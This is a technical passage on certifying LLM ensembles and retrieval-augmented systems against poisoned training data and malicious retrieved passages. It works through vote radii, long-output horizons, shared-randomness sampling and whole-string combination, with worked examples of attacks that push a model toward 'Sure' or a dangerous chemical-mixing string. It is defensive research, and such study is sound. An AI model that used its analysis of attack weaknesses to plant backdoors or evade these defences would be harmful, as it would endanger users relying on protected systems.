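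The same reasoning leads to a formula that requires no search. Number the rivals from the most votes to the fewest, as V_1, V_2 and so on. For an outright win, k must be at least

(V_1 + … + V_s − s(v − 1)) / (s + 1)

for every s, and the validity radius is the largest of these values, rounded up. For the 10–10–0 vote, s = 1 gives 5.5 and s = 2 gives 7.3, so the radius is 8. For the 12–5–3 vote, s = 1 gives 5 and s = 2 gives 4.3, so it is 5.

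An implementation should keep the number of flips separate from t's final vote count, because the two are equal only when t starts with no votes. Ghitu and Wicker's procedure tracks the running total of votes for t, which ends at 8 in the 12–5–3 vote. Since t started with 3 of those votes, the radius is 5.

### Adding a run-off

A plurality vote does not use a member's ranking of the tokens that member did not name. Run-off Election, a voting rule from 2023 first tested on image classifiers, adds a second round that uses this information. The members vote as before, and the two tokens with the most votes advance. Each member then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

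Suppose nine of 20 members vote for "Sorry", eight for "I" and three for "Unfortunately". Under a plurality vote, one flip from "Sorry" to "I" changes the result. If the three members that voted for "Unfortunately" rank "Sorry" above "I", then "Sorry" wins the run-off by 12 to 8, and the attacker needs three flips to reverse that result.

A certificate for the run-off also has to cover attacks on the first round. One such attack keeps the winner out of the run-off by making two other tokens overtake it. In the example this takes four flips, which could leave "I" with 8 votes, "Unfortunately" with 7 and "Sorry" with 5. Another attack replaces the winner's opponent in the run-off with a token that more members rank above the winner. If the members that named "I" also rank "Sorry" above "Unfortunately", this second attack takes more than three flips in the example, so the stability radius is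 3 instead of 1.

The run-off can also make a specific unwanted token harder to produce, because members that split their votes between two acceptable tokens in the first round can all vote for the same one in the second. In the 10–10–0 vote, "Sure" would have to beat one of the two leading tokens in the second round. If every uncorrupted member ranks "Sure" below both, the attacker must corrupt 11 of the 20 members, compared with eight under plurality.

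But a run-off can also lower the validity radius when the unwanted token is a common second choice. In the 12–5–3 vote, suppose the five members that voted for "I" rank "Sure" above "Sorry". If three votes flip from "Sorry" to "Sure", the first round gives "Sorry" 9 votes, "Sure" 6 and "I" 5. "Sure" enters the run-off, picks up the five votes from "I" and wins by 11 to 9, so its validity radius is 3 instead of 5. Better stability does not guarantee better validity, so a developer who cares about particular harmful tokens would need to compute their radii under both rules.

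### Margins for averaged probabilities

A system that averages its members' probabilities and always takes the most probable token can also have a certificate. For the chosen token a and a rival c, let d_i be the probability that member i gives to a minus the probability it gives to c. The ensemble's margin is the average of the d_i over the S members. At worst, a corrupted member assigns probability 1 to c and 0 to a, so its d_i becomes −1. Since d_i was at most 1 before the attack, each corrupted member lowers the margin by at most 2/S. A margin above 2k/S over every rival therefore certifies the token against k corrupted members.

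This bound treats every member as if it had been certain of a, so using the actual probabilities gives a tighter one. Corrupting member i lowers the margin by (1 + d_i)/S, so the attacker's best choice is to corrupt the k members with the largest d_i. The token stays the same if the d_i of the remaining members add up to more than k, and the developer can check this for each rival in turn.

With 20 members that each give "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.2, the margin is 0.4. The general bound certifies the token against up to three corrupted members. The tighter calculation certifies it against five, because the other 15 members contribute 15 × 0.4 = 6, which is more than 5. With six corrupted members, the remaining 14 contribute 5.6, which is less than 6.

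Voting would have done better on these members, since all 20 choose "Sorry" and the result would stay the same after ten flipped votes if "Sorry" wins ties. Averaging helps when the members that favor one token prefer it much more strongly than the others prefer its rival. If ten members give "Sorry" 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, and the other ten give them 0.45 and 0.55, the vote is tied and certifies nothing. The averages are 0.70 and 0.30, and the tighter calculation certifies four corrupted members. Which rule gives the larger radius therefore depends on the prompt.

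The margin protects only the greedy choice, not a token drawn by random sampling.

### Retrieved passages in place of shards

The same margins can protect a system against bad text it reads while answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. One malicious passage can then control the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, cite Google's AI-written search summaries, which drew on unreliable web pages and suggested putting glue on pizza.

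Their defence, RobustRAG, divides the passages into separate groups and runs the same model once for each group. These runs take the place of the member models, and no training is needed. One of its two versions combines the runs' next-token probabilities at each position and accepts the leading token only if its margin over the runner-up exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the system has to choose the token without relying on the passages, for instance by running the model without them.

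The threshold makes it harder to insert a chosen token and easier to block the original one. With ten passages in ten groups and a margin of 0.4 for the leading token, each corrupted group can shift the average margin by at most 0.2. Without a threshold, a rival needs at least three corrupted groups to take the lead. With a threshold of 0.2, the rival must lead by more than 0.2, which takes at least four. However, a single corrupted group may now be enough to lower the original token's margin to 0.2, and the system then rejects it. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how good the fallback is.

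Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, the model's weights and the user's question, and who can write anything in the malicious passages and place them at any rank. But the attacker cannot control most of the search results. Their evaluation mainly uses one malicious passage among ten, which they consider realistic for web search because the search engine itself is trustworthy. They also point out that no method can recover the right answer from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumber the malicious ones. A member trained on one shard of data usually learns something about most prompts, but only two or three of ten retrieved passages may contain the answer, so the margin can be small even without an attack.

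For question answering, RobustRAG certifies whether the final answer is correct, which allows some variation in the individual tokens. On RealtimeQA, a question-answering dataset, it answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack and certified a correct answer for 38%. Putting all the passages into one prompt gave 69% correct answers and no certificates. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The gap between the 38% and the results under real attacks is expected, because a certificate has to hold against any passage an attacker could write.

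### When one example cannot control a shard

All the radii for training data above rest on the assumption that a single poisoned example completely controls its member model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with a calculation of how many poisoned examples each member can withstand. Its method, EnsembleCert, is a white-box certificate, meaning it uses the members' internal workings as well as their votes.

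They consider a weaker attacker, who can change the labels of training images but cannot add or alter images. Levine and Feizi had already designed a version of partition voting for this case. It sorts the images into shards without using their labels, so a changed label never moves an image to another shard. Because the images are trustworthy, the developer can use all of them, without their labels, to train a shared feature extractor that every member builds on.

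EnsembleCert starts with a table that gives, for each member and each possible label, the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change in that member's shard to make the member vote for that label. The validity radius of a label is the smallest sum of these numbers over any set of vote changes that makes the label win. If every vote change requires changing one training label, this radius is the same as in the vote-counting formula.

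The best attack can change when some votes take more changed labels to alter than others. An attacker might have to change nine labels to make a member that votes for the leader vote for the target, but only two to make it vote for some other label. Switching one such member to the target narrows the gap between leader and target by two votes and takes nine changes. Switching two of them to other labels narrows the gap by the same amount and takes four. Finding the combination that takes the fewest changes is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items under a limit on their total weight. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that, for each label, the time this takes grows only with the square of the number of shards.

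The proof uses a shortcut that works for stability but not for validity. To find the stability radius, it is enough to compute the fewest flips each label needs to overtake the current leader, ignoring all other labels. If a third label finishes on top, the attack has still changed the result, and the attacker could have aimed for that label with no more flips. For one specific target, the shortcut can give too low a number. In the 10–10–0 vote, "Sure" needs six flips to overtake "Sorry" but eight to win.

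The difficult part is filling in the cost table. The main experiments use neural networks of infinite width, a mathematical idealisation whose predictions follow a much simpler formula. Such a network in effect scores a test image by adding up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its image is to the test image. With strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits its training data, the weights do not depend on the labels. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is then to change labels in order of contribution, largest first, until the total changes sign. With more classes, the exact number of changes needed to reach a particular label is hard to compute, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds, which gave nearly identical certificates in the tests.

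In strongly regularised models, using more shards weakened the certificates, although stronger certificates are the usual reason for using many shards. With ten shards on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified images had certificates covering at least 219 changed labels, whereas counting votes among ten members could never certify more than five. With 1,000 shards, the median fell to 173, no better than vote counting, because each shard was so small that one changed label could be enough to change its member's vote. On handwritten digits, the median fell from 356 changed labels with 12 shards to 82 with 1,200. With very weak regularisation, more shards did improve the certificates.

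In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, a single model's predictions for some images were certified against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's method certified none beyond 500. Splitting the data may therefore weaken the guarantee when a developer can calculate a model's own resistance to poisoning.

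No comparable calculation exists for language models. The closest equivalent of a changed label is probably a preference example in which the attacker has swapped the preferred and rejected answers, but a fine-tuned language model has finite width and does not reduce to a fixed sum over its training labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested finite networks on CIFAR-10, using a different method to bound how far training could move the weights. They describe this method as loose and say its bounds can become useless after a few training steps. Until someone finds a tighter method, certificates for language models have to count every shard that contains a poisoned example as lost.

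## Carrying the certificate through a long output

Under deterministic decoding, a developer can extend the certificate from the first token to a whole reply, because each token that the attacker cannot change keeps the prefix the same for the next one.

### From one token to a whole reply

Suppose the attacker corrupts at most k members and every token of the reply has a stability radius above k. All members receive the same prompt, so the uncorrupted ones cast their original first votes, and the first token stays the same. If the first i − 1 tokens stay the same, the uncorrupted members receive the original prefix and cast their original votes at position i. At most k votes differ, which is too few to change token i. By induction, the attack changes nothing in the reply, including its length, because the ensemble also votes on the token that ends the reply.

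The radius of the whole reply is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens. It cannot be larger under the worst-case assumption, because an attacker who can overturn the narrowest vote can have the corrupted members behave normally until that position. Ghitu and Wicker use the same rule, but their short proof shows only that an attack of this size would succeed. The induction is needed to show that smaller attacks fail.

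The attacker corrupts each member once, during training, and that member can then cast a bad vote at every position. With k corrupted members, there can be up to k bad votes on the fiftieth token, the same as on the first. Privacy budgets, by contrast, add up over tokens.

The table follows an ensemble of 20 members through a ten-token refusal. The chosen token wins ties.

| Position | Chosen token | Its votes | Runner-up's votes | Stability radius | Smallest radius so far |
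|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry | 17 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | , | 20 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | I | 18 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | can't | 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | help | 16 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | with | 19 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | that | 11 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | request | 12 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | . | 15 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | (end of reply) | 18 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The certified horizon is the number of consecutive tokens from the start whose radii all exceed the poisoning budget. With one poisoned example, it covers all ten tokens. With two to four it covers six, with five to seven it covers three, and with eight it covers none, even though the comma alone could withstand ten poisoned examples.

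The vote at position 7 ends the horizon for a budget of two, even if changing that token would be harmless. If the runner-up there is "your", for example, the reply would be a refusal either way. The later tokens have radii of 5, 6 and 9, but these don't extend the horizon because they hold only after "that". The average radius of the ten tokens, 7.2, is therefore almost useless for judging how much of the reply is safe.

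Longer replies are more likely to include a vote that is too narrow for a given budget. If 2% of votes are too narrow and they occur independently, a 100-token reply has only a 13% chance of containing none.

### Keeping an unwanted string out

Making the ensemble produce a particular string is harder than changing its reply, because the attacker has to win the vote on every token in the string instead of just one.

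Suppose the string is "Mix bleach with ammonia", at the start of a reply. The developer gives the members the prompt and computes the validity radius of "Mix", then adds "Mix" to the prefix and computes the radius of "bleach", and so on. Say the four radii are 8, 4, 0 and 9. The zero means that after "Mix bleach", the ensemble would choose "with" without any attack. An attacker with eight poisoned examples could get no further than "with", so producing the whole string takes at least nine. In general, the radius of a string is at least the largest of its tokens' radii.

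Ghitu and Wicker instead use the smallest radius, which would be 0 here. This never overstates the protection, but it is very loose. Most fluent sentences contain some token that the ensemble would choose by itself given the earlier words, and one such token makes the smallest radius 0. The smallest radius is the right number for the stricter requirement that the ensemble must not continue the string from any point, even if something else wrote the beginning. Their experiments test validity in this way, by assuming that the model has already written the first part of an unsafe answer.

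Even the largest per-position radius can underestimate the radius for the whole string, because the attacker has to use the same corrupted members at every position. Suppose an ensemble has three members and the unwanted string has three tokens. At each position, a different member votes for the unwanted token and the other two agree on something else. Corrupting either of the other two is enough to win that position, so all three radii are 1. But each member already votes for the unwanted token at one position, where corrupting it gains nothing. No single corrupted member can therefore produce all three tokens, and the true radius is 2. Finding the exact radius for a larger ensemble requires searching over sets of members.

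An attacker who would be satisfied with any of several strings will pick the easiest. The radius for a set of strings is therefore at least

min over strings ( max over tokens in the string ( validity radius of the token ) ).

If "Combine ammonia and bleach" has a largest radius of 6, adding it to the set lowers the certificate from 9 to 6. Adding more strings never raises the certificate.

In practice, a developer cannot list every dangerous string. An instruction with ten places that each allow three wordings has 59,049 versions, and the members have to vote again wherever the prefix differs. The instruction can also follow any harmless opening, use another language, or refer to "the two bottles under your sink" without naming a chemical. A certificate for a list of strings does not protect against paraphrases missing from the list.

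### Following every branch

The opposite approach is to work out everything the attacker could make the ensemble write, then check whether any of it is harmful. Xiang and colleagues do this for corrupted search results. Their procedure starts from an empty reply and tracks every next token the malicious passages could cause, along with the partial reply each one leads to. If the gap between the two leading tokens stays large enough on every branch, the procedure ends with a finite list of possible replies. The developer can then certify the worst reply on the list.

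The same search would work with members trained on shards. At each position, the attacker can reach any token with a validity radius no larger than k. At position 7 in the table, with a budget of two, these tokens are "that" and "your". Assuming the remaining vote went to a third token, every other token would require corrupting seven members. The developer would run the ensemble a second time with "your" in the prefix and continue from there. If both branches end in a refusal and never split again, the attacker can change the wording of the reply but cannot stop it from being a refusal.

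The search takes longer the more often the votes are close. If every branch split in two ten times, there would be 1,024 possible replies to check. The search becomes impractical if the attacker can make a token with no votes win, because then nearly any token in the vocabulary could come next.

*COPA* (2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from recorded data, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next, much as each token changes the prefix. It combines policies trained on separate parts of the data and offers two kinds of certificate. One covers the choice of action in a single situation. The other is a lower bound on the total reward over a whole run, computed by searching through the actions an attacker could cause. The reward bound allows for harmless changes in action, much as a list of acceptable replies allows for harmless changes in wording.

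### When the output is sampled

The induction fails if the ensemble draws each token at random from the members' averaged probabilities. This is equivalent to picking one member at random at each position and drawing the token from that member's distribution. If k of the S members are corrupted, the chance of picking a corrupted one is k/S, so the attacker can change the probability of any token, or any set of possible tokens, at that position by at most k/S.

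To compare whole replies, imagine the clean and the poisoned ensemble writing side by side with the same random picks. Until a corrupted member comes up, both have the same prefix and draw the same token. The chance that they diverge within T tokens is therefore at most

1 − (1 − k/S)^T.

With one corrupted member among 20 and a reply of 100 tokens, the bound is 1 − 0.95^100, or 0.994. Even if the clean ensemble never gives a harmful reply, the poisoned one could give a harmful reply up to 99.4% of the time. The bound exceeds one half at the fourteenth token. With 500 shards, the bound for a 100-token reply would be 0.18, and bringing it below 0.05 would take about 1,950 shards for each poisoned example.

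Without further assumptions, no proof can give a tighter bound than the formula above. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) found exactly how much small changes to a series of random outputs can add up when each step may depend on earlier ones. If the only change allowed at each step is a shift in probabilities of at most δ, the total over T steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T, and some processes reach this limit. Setting δ to k/S gives the formula above. An attacker reaches the limit here by making the corrupted member always choose a token that the honest members never would.

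The probability of producing an exact string can be far lower than this probability of diverging. If no honest member supports any part of a four-token string, the system has to pick the corrupted member four times in a row to produce it, which has a probability of 1 in 160,000. But once the corrupted member has supplied "Sure", the honest members may well supply the rest.

### Sharing the random numbers

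Members can also sample their votes, as they do in Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, and the ensemble then takes the plurality of these random choices. Ghitu and Wicker give no rule for the random draws, but a certificate needs one because certified robustness only makes sense for deterministic predictions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022, *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*).

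Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this problem. Each uncorrupted member's vote then depends only on the prefix and the fixed numbers, so the induction works as before. But if each member has its own numbers, the votes scatter even when the members' predictions agree. Suppose 20 identical members each assign equal probability to five tokens. With separate random numbers, each token gets about four votes, and one or two corrupted members can usually change the result. With shared numbers, all 20 vote for the same token, and it takes 11 corrupted members to change the result.

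Coupled Gumbel sampling is a way for the members to share random numbers. At each position, the system draws one number per token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Each member divides the logarithm of a token's probability by the temperature, adds the token's random number, and votes for the token with the highest total. Each vote is an exact sample from that member's distribution at that temperature.

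*Parallel Sampling via Counting* (Anari, Gao and Rubinstein, 2024) describes an equivalent version that is easier to work through by hand. The system draws a random waiting time for each token from an exponential distribution. Each member divides these times by its own probabilities and votes for the token with the smallest result. Suppose one member gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "I" 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 each. If the waiting times are 0.3 for "Sorry" and 1.2 for "I", both members vote for "Sorry". If the times are 0.9 and 0.7, the first member gets 1.5 and 1.75 and votes for "Sorry", while the second gets 1.8 and 1.4 and votes for "I". Over all draws, the two members agree 90% of the time, compared with 50% if they sampled separately.

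Agreement depends on d, the total variation distance between the two members' distributions (0.1 in this example). Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) prove in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that Gumbel sampling makes two models agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). No method can guarantee more if each model chooses without seeing the other's probabilities. On real next-token distributions, they found that Gumbel sampling often came close to 1 − d, the highest agreement any method could achieve, even one that uses both models' probabilities.

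A method called optimal coupling always reaches 1 − d, but it needs both distributions at the moment of the draw. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends it for comparing an AI agent's actual run with a hypothetical one. Using it in a voting ensemble would be a mistake, because an honest member's vote would then depend on another member's probabilities, so a corrupted member could change votes other than its own.

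For more than two members, Anari and colleagues bound the chance that the votes are not unanimous. For each token, take the highest and lowest probabilities that any member gives it. The chance of a split is at most the sum over all tokens of the difference between the two, divided by the sum of the highest probabilities. If 20 members all give "Sorry" between 0.55 and 0.65 and "I" between 0.35 and 0.45, the bound is 0.2/1.1, so the vote is unanimous at least 82% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be quite uncertain about the next token and still have a high stability radius, as long as its members give similar probabilities.

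Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use coupled Gumbel sampling in their private-prediction system, which adds more noise when models disagree. They had found that greedy decoding produced repetitive text, on which the models agreed unusually often, so the privacy loss looked lower than it would for normal text. With shared random numbers, repetition and diversity came within a fraction of a percent of human text over 256 tokens. Although they did not design the method to defend against poisoning, it makes votes deterministic once the random numbers are known, as a vote certificate requires. Repetition may similarly inflate certified horizons measured under greedy decoding.

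The implementation must use the same random numbers in both runs that the certificate compares. An ordinary random number generator returns the next number in a sequence each time the program calls it. If a corrupted member caused one extra call, all the later numbers would change, and so might the honest members' votes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends computing each number directly from a key instead. In an ensemble, the key could consist of a seed for the conversation, the position and the token. The seed must not depend on the untrusted training data. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also switched off a reduced-precision mode on their graphics processors and checked that repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical votes.

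The certificate applies to one reply, produced with one set of random numbers. It would hold even if the attacker had known those numbers before poisoning the data. Each draw of random numbers gives a reply with its own radius. If 90% of possible draws give replies with a radius above k, an attacker with k poisoned examples can change the probability of any kind of reply, such as a harmful one, by at most 10 percentage points. A developer can estimate that share by generating many replies to the same prompt. The share may be too low to be useful, depending on how similar the members are. By contrast, the bound for averaged probabilities is 0.994 even if all 20 members are identical before the attack.

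### Certifying many prompts at once

The certificates so far let the attacker choose the worst set of members separately for each reply. A real attacker has to choose once, before anyone sends a prompt, and members worth corrupting for one prompt may be useless for another.

Ooi's thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, supervised by Wicker, illustrates the difference with three models that classify three images. Each image gets two correct votes and one wrong one, and an attacker can corrupt one model. No image has a certificate on its own, because changing one vote can reverse its result. But each model is already wrong about one image, so corrupting it can make at most the other two results wrong. At least one of the three images therefore keeps its correct label, although nobody can say in advance which one. The arithmetic is the same as for the three-token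 string.

Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of collective certificate for ensembles of classifiers. They search all the changes within the attacker's budget for the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. Subtracting that number from the batch size gives the number of predictions guaranteed not to change. The search is an integer program, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with batch size. To save time, a developer can split the batch into smaller groups and add up their worst cases. The guarantee still holds, but it may cover fewer predictions. Groups of one give the ordinary certificate for single predictions. On image datasets, Ooi certified up to 14% more test images collectively than by treating each image separately. For an ensemble of 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, certifying a batch of 1,000 images took an average of 12 to 24 minutes at small attack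 budgets.

Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to text, with one version for stability and one for validity. Their program computes A(K), the largest fraction of prompts on which an attacker with budget K can gain enough votes to succeed. Their theorem states that at least N × A(K) of the N prompts keep their original predictions, but the correct number is N × (1 − A(K)). If an attacker could break every prompt, A(K) would be 1, and the printed theorem would guarantee that all the prompts survive. Chen and colleagues subtract the broken predictions from the total, as the corrected formula does, and Ooi describes the maximum as the worst-case error.

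The printed program has another slip. Ghitu and Wicker explain that a member already voting for the attacker's token is of no further use to the attacker, but their formula reverses the two cases and counts only those members. Their stability version also considers only the runner-up as a possible replacement, whereas Chen and colleagues check every label. Suppose ten members cast 4, 3 and 3 votes for three tokens. An attacker who corrupts two of the second token's supporters can make the third win with 5 votes. A program that considers only the runner-up counts no gain from corrupting those two members, so it can undercount the prompts that one attack breaks.

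For validity, a developer can write the condition directly. If every corrupted member votes for the unwanted token t, a prompt is broken when

v_t + (corrupted members that did not already vote for t) > V_c − (corrupted members that voted for c)

for every rival c, where v_t and V_c are the votes before the attack. For a rival that t would beat in a tie, "≥" replaces ">". The program then looks for the set of K members that breaks the most prompts.

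Even with the direction corrected, the guarantee covers only a fraction of the batch. If at most 10 of 100 prompts can be broken at once, at least 90 replies will survive any single attack, but the attacker chooses which ones do not. The 90% figure doesn't help a user judge a single reply, because an attacker whose budget covers that reply's own radius may have used all of it on that reply. This danger is realistic, since someone who plants a backdoor usually cares about only a few particular prompts. The collective certificate is more informative about averages, such as accuracy on a test set.

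The collective certificate is also harder to apply to a horizon of several tokens than to single tokens. Ghitu and Wicker compute a separate collective certificate for each token position and combine them into an average length, which they call a proxy for stability. They count the votes at the fifth position as if every reply in the batch still had its original first four tokens, but the attack may already have changed some replies.

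Ghitu and Wicker's main argument for the method concerns conversations. They count an attack as successful only if the ensemble gives dangerous advice and then stands by it when the user asks, "Are you sure?" Because the attacker has to win every turn, the attack fails if the largest number of turns it can break is smaller than the total number of turns. But the second prompt contains the first reply, so the developer has to count the second set of votes with the harmful advice already in the conversation. Honest members may defend that advice because it appears there, which would make the second turn easier for the attacker to win than the first. The definition of success also favors the defender, since a user may act on the first answer without questioning it.

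## Combining phrases or whole responses instead of tokens

An ensemble that combines predictions after every token picks each token without checking whether its members would agree on the tokens that follow. It can therefore produce text that no single member would write. Combining longer pieces of text avoids this, but members agree less often on a long piece than on a single token.

### Why tokens and whole strings give different results

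Suppose two models each write two tokens. For both models, the first token is x with probability 0.6 and w with probability 0.4. After w, both always write v. After x, the first model always writes y and the second always writes z.

| String | First model | Second model | Product rule, whole strings | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x y | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x z | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| w v | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

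When applied to whole strings, the product rule always returns "w v". When applied token by token, it gives x a score of 0.6 and w 0.4, so greedy decoding always picks x and random sampling picks it 60% of the time. After x, every possible next token has a probability of zero under at least one model, so all the products are zero and the system cannot continue.

Real models never output exactly zero, so a real system would keep generating. If each model gave the other's second token a probability of one in a million, y and z would each score 0.001 after x, and rescaling would raise both to about one half. The output would look normal even though one of the models would almost never have written it. With the same numbers, the whole-string product still returns "w v" 99.7% of the time. The token-level system rescales after every token, which discards the evidence that the models barely agreed,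 whereas the string-level system rescales only once, at the end.

Averaging whole strings is much simpler, since it amounts to picking one member at random to write the entire reply. It also limits poisoning, because k corrupted members out of S can change the probability of any set of replies by at most k/S, however long the replies are. With one corrupted member among 20, the limit is 5%, compared with 99.4% when the system averages token by token over 100 tokens. But the attacker then controls every word of the affected replies, and the other replies are only as good as one shard's model can make them. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy of a whole-string average equals the average of its members' accuracies, so it can never be more accurate than the best member.

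In their test with the physicist and author openings, they also scored 200 completions with both the whole-string product and the token-level product. They compared these scores with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", which states the intended meaning directly. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token-level product, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test used one small model and one pair of openings, and a search guided by the token-level product produced the 200 completions, so the gap may be different elsewhere.

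### Sequential Monte Carlo

Computing a whole-string product exactly would require scoring every possible string, and there are infinitely many. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, a general method for sampling from distributions that are too large to compute. It works on several drafts at once. The steps under the product rule are as follows.

1. **Start.** The system creates M empty drafts, each with a weight of 1.
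2. **Extend.** For each draft, every model predicts the next token. The system multiplies the predictions, rescales them and draws a token.
3. **Reweight.** The system multiplies the draft's weight by the sum of the scores before rescaling. This sum is small when the models disagree, so the weight records what token-level combination discards.
4. **Resample.** When a few drafts hold most of the weight, the system draws M drafts from the current set in proportion to their weights. Promising drafts get copied, poor ones disappear, and all the weights become equal again.
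5. **Finish.** Once every draft has ended, the system outputs one of them, chosen in proportion to weight.

With ten drafts in the example above, about six would begin with x. Their weights would fall to zero at the next step, leaving only copies of "w v". The method would fail only if all ten drafts began with x, which has a probability of 0.6%. With a single draft, there is no other draft to weigh it against, so the method reduces to token-level combination. As M grows, the output approaches the true string-level distribution.

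Chan and colleagues tested the method with ten drafts on pairs of prompts given to the same model. The table shows the expected accuracy, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Better single prompt | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Writing JSON to a given schema | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
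| School mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The other two models gave more mixed results. On school mathematics, the product raised Phi-4's accuracy from 15.4% to 33.1% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 84.8% to 77.2%. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining helps most on questions where both prompts sometimes produce correct answers, and helps little when one prompt already succeeds or both fail.

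The gain comes partly from the choice of rule and partly from working with whole strings. When Phi-4 sorted words under the minimum rule, moving from tokens to whole strings raised accuracy from 26.6% to 29.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Across the tasks, accuracy under the minimum and product rules tended to rise over the first few drafts and level off by about ten. Switching off the resampling step made almost no difference, so most of the effect seems to come from the weights.

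Llama alone took 0.33 seconds to write one JSON document. It took 1.93 seconds with token-level combination and 4.62 seconds with ten drafts. Models with different vocabularies have to combine their predictions byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds. Models fine-tuned from one base model share a vocabulary, so they don't need to do this.

No poisoning certificate seems to be known for this kind of sampler. Chan and colleagues do not consider an attacker, and under the product rule, combining whole strings can give a corrupted member more influence. Suppose 19 honest members give "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.09 and "Sure" 0.01, and agree on everything after that. A corrupted member gives one millionth to every token of a refusal but goes along with the others after "Sure". With 20 members, each of these tiny probabilities roughly halves a refusal's score. If the members are combined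 token by token, "Sure" has only about a 2% chance of being the first token. If they are combined over whole strings, the score of a ten-token refusal falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the product begins with "Sure" more than 90% of the time. Adding drafts helps the attacker because it brings the sampler closer to this whole-string distribution.

### Voting on phrases

Ghitu and Wicker propose a compromise that still uses voting. Each member writes the next m tokens alone, and the phrase with the most votes is added to the shared text. All members then continue from there. A corrupted member still has only one vote per phrase, so the formulas for the stability and validity radii work as before, with phrases in place of tokens. At least one member must also have written the winning phrase in full.

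Masked diffusion models fill in the tokens of a text in no fixed order, so they have no common next token for which to combine their predictions. The method in *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) instead passes the most promising partial draft between such models every 16 or 32 steps.

Votes split more as phrases get longer. Suppose that at each token, 90% of the members still following the common wording continue to follow it. Of 20 members, 18 would agree on one token, about 12 on a five-token phrase and two or three on a 20-token phrase. If the other eight members all write different five-token phrases, the winning phrase has a stability radius of 6. Voting token by token could give a radius of 9 at every position, because members outvoted on one token receive the winning token and can rejoin the majority on the next.

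But phrase voting can also give a larger radius. Suppose 12 members write the same refusal and eight begin with "Sure" but continue in eight different ways. The vote on the first token is 12 to 8, which gives a radius of 3. The vote on the phrase is 12 to 1, which gives a radius of 6, because the attacker has to gather support for one particular continuation. This may be why Ghitu and Wicker describe phrase certificates as potentially looser in one place and tighter in another.

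Ghitu and Wicker use phrases mainly for speed. To check whether an ensemble could produce a known harmful response, they prompt every member again at each token of that response. For 20 members and 60 tokens this takes 1,200 prompts, and with five-token phrases it takes 240. However, a transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute its predictions at every position of a known text in a single pass. A developer could therefore check single tokens with one pass per member, so the saving from phrases depends on how Ghitu and Wicker ran the check. They report no saving for stability, because each member generates its answer only once however the votes are counted.

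Ghitu and Wicker tested five-token phrases on ensembles of 20 members built from two small models, OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B, which they had trained on human preferences between answers. The first two phrases were about as stable as in token-level voting, but the third to fifth were considerably more stable. When they read the answers, they found the members tended to default to stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information". Validity showed a similar pattern over 60 tokens. They add that small shards strengthen the effect, because each member has less data to learn from.

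The radii are therefore higher because the members have learned to give the same stock answer, and may not be as high for prompts that call for a detailed reply. As with single tokens, high radii late in a reply don't extend its certified part.

It is also unclear what kind of system the stability results describe. Ghitu and Wicker write that each member's answer was generated once and stored, which suggests that the members generated their answers separately and that the votes came from cutting those answers into phrases. If so, a member's second phrase continued its own first phrase, even if another phrase had won. The certificates would then apply to a system that assembles its reply from parts of separate answers, which may not fit together.

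### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues combine complete responses. Their method, consensus sampling, takes a response written by one member and checks whether several members could plausibly have written it. It does not count votes, because two models rarely write exactly the same long response. The developer chooses h, the number of members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

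1. The system picks one of the S members at random, and that member writes a complete response.
2. Every member computes the probability that it would have written this response, by multiplying its probabilities for the tokens.
3. The system accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the h lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all S.
4. If the system rejects the response, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains.

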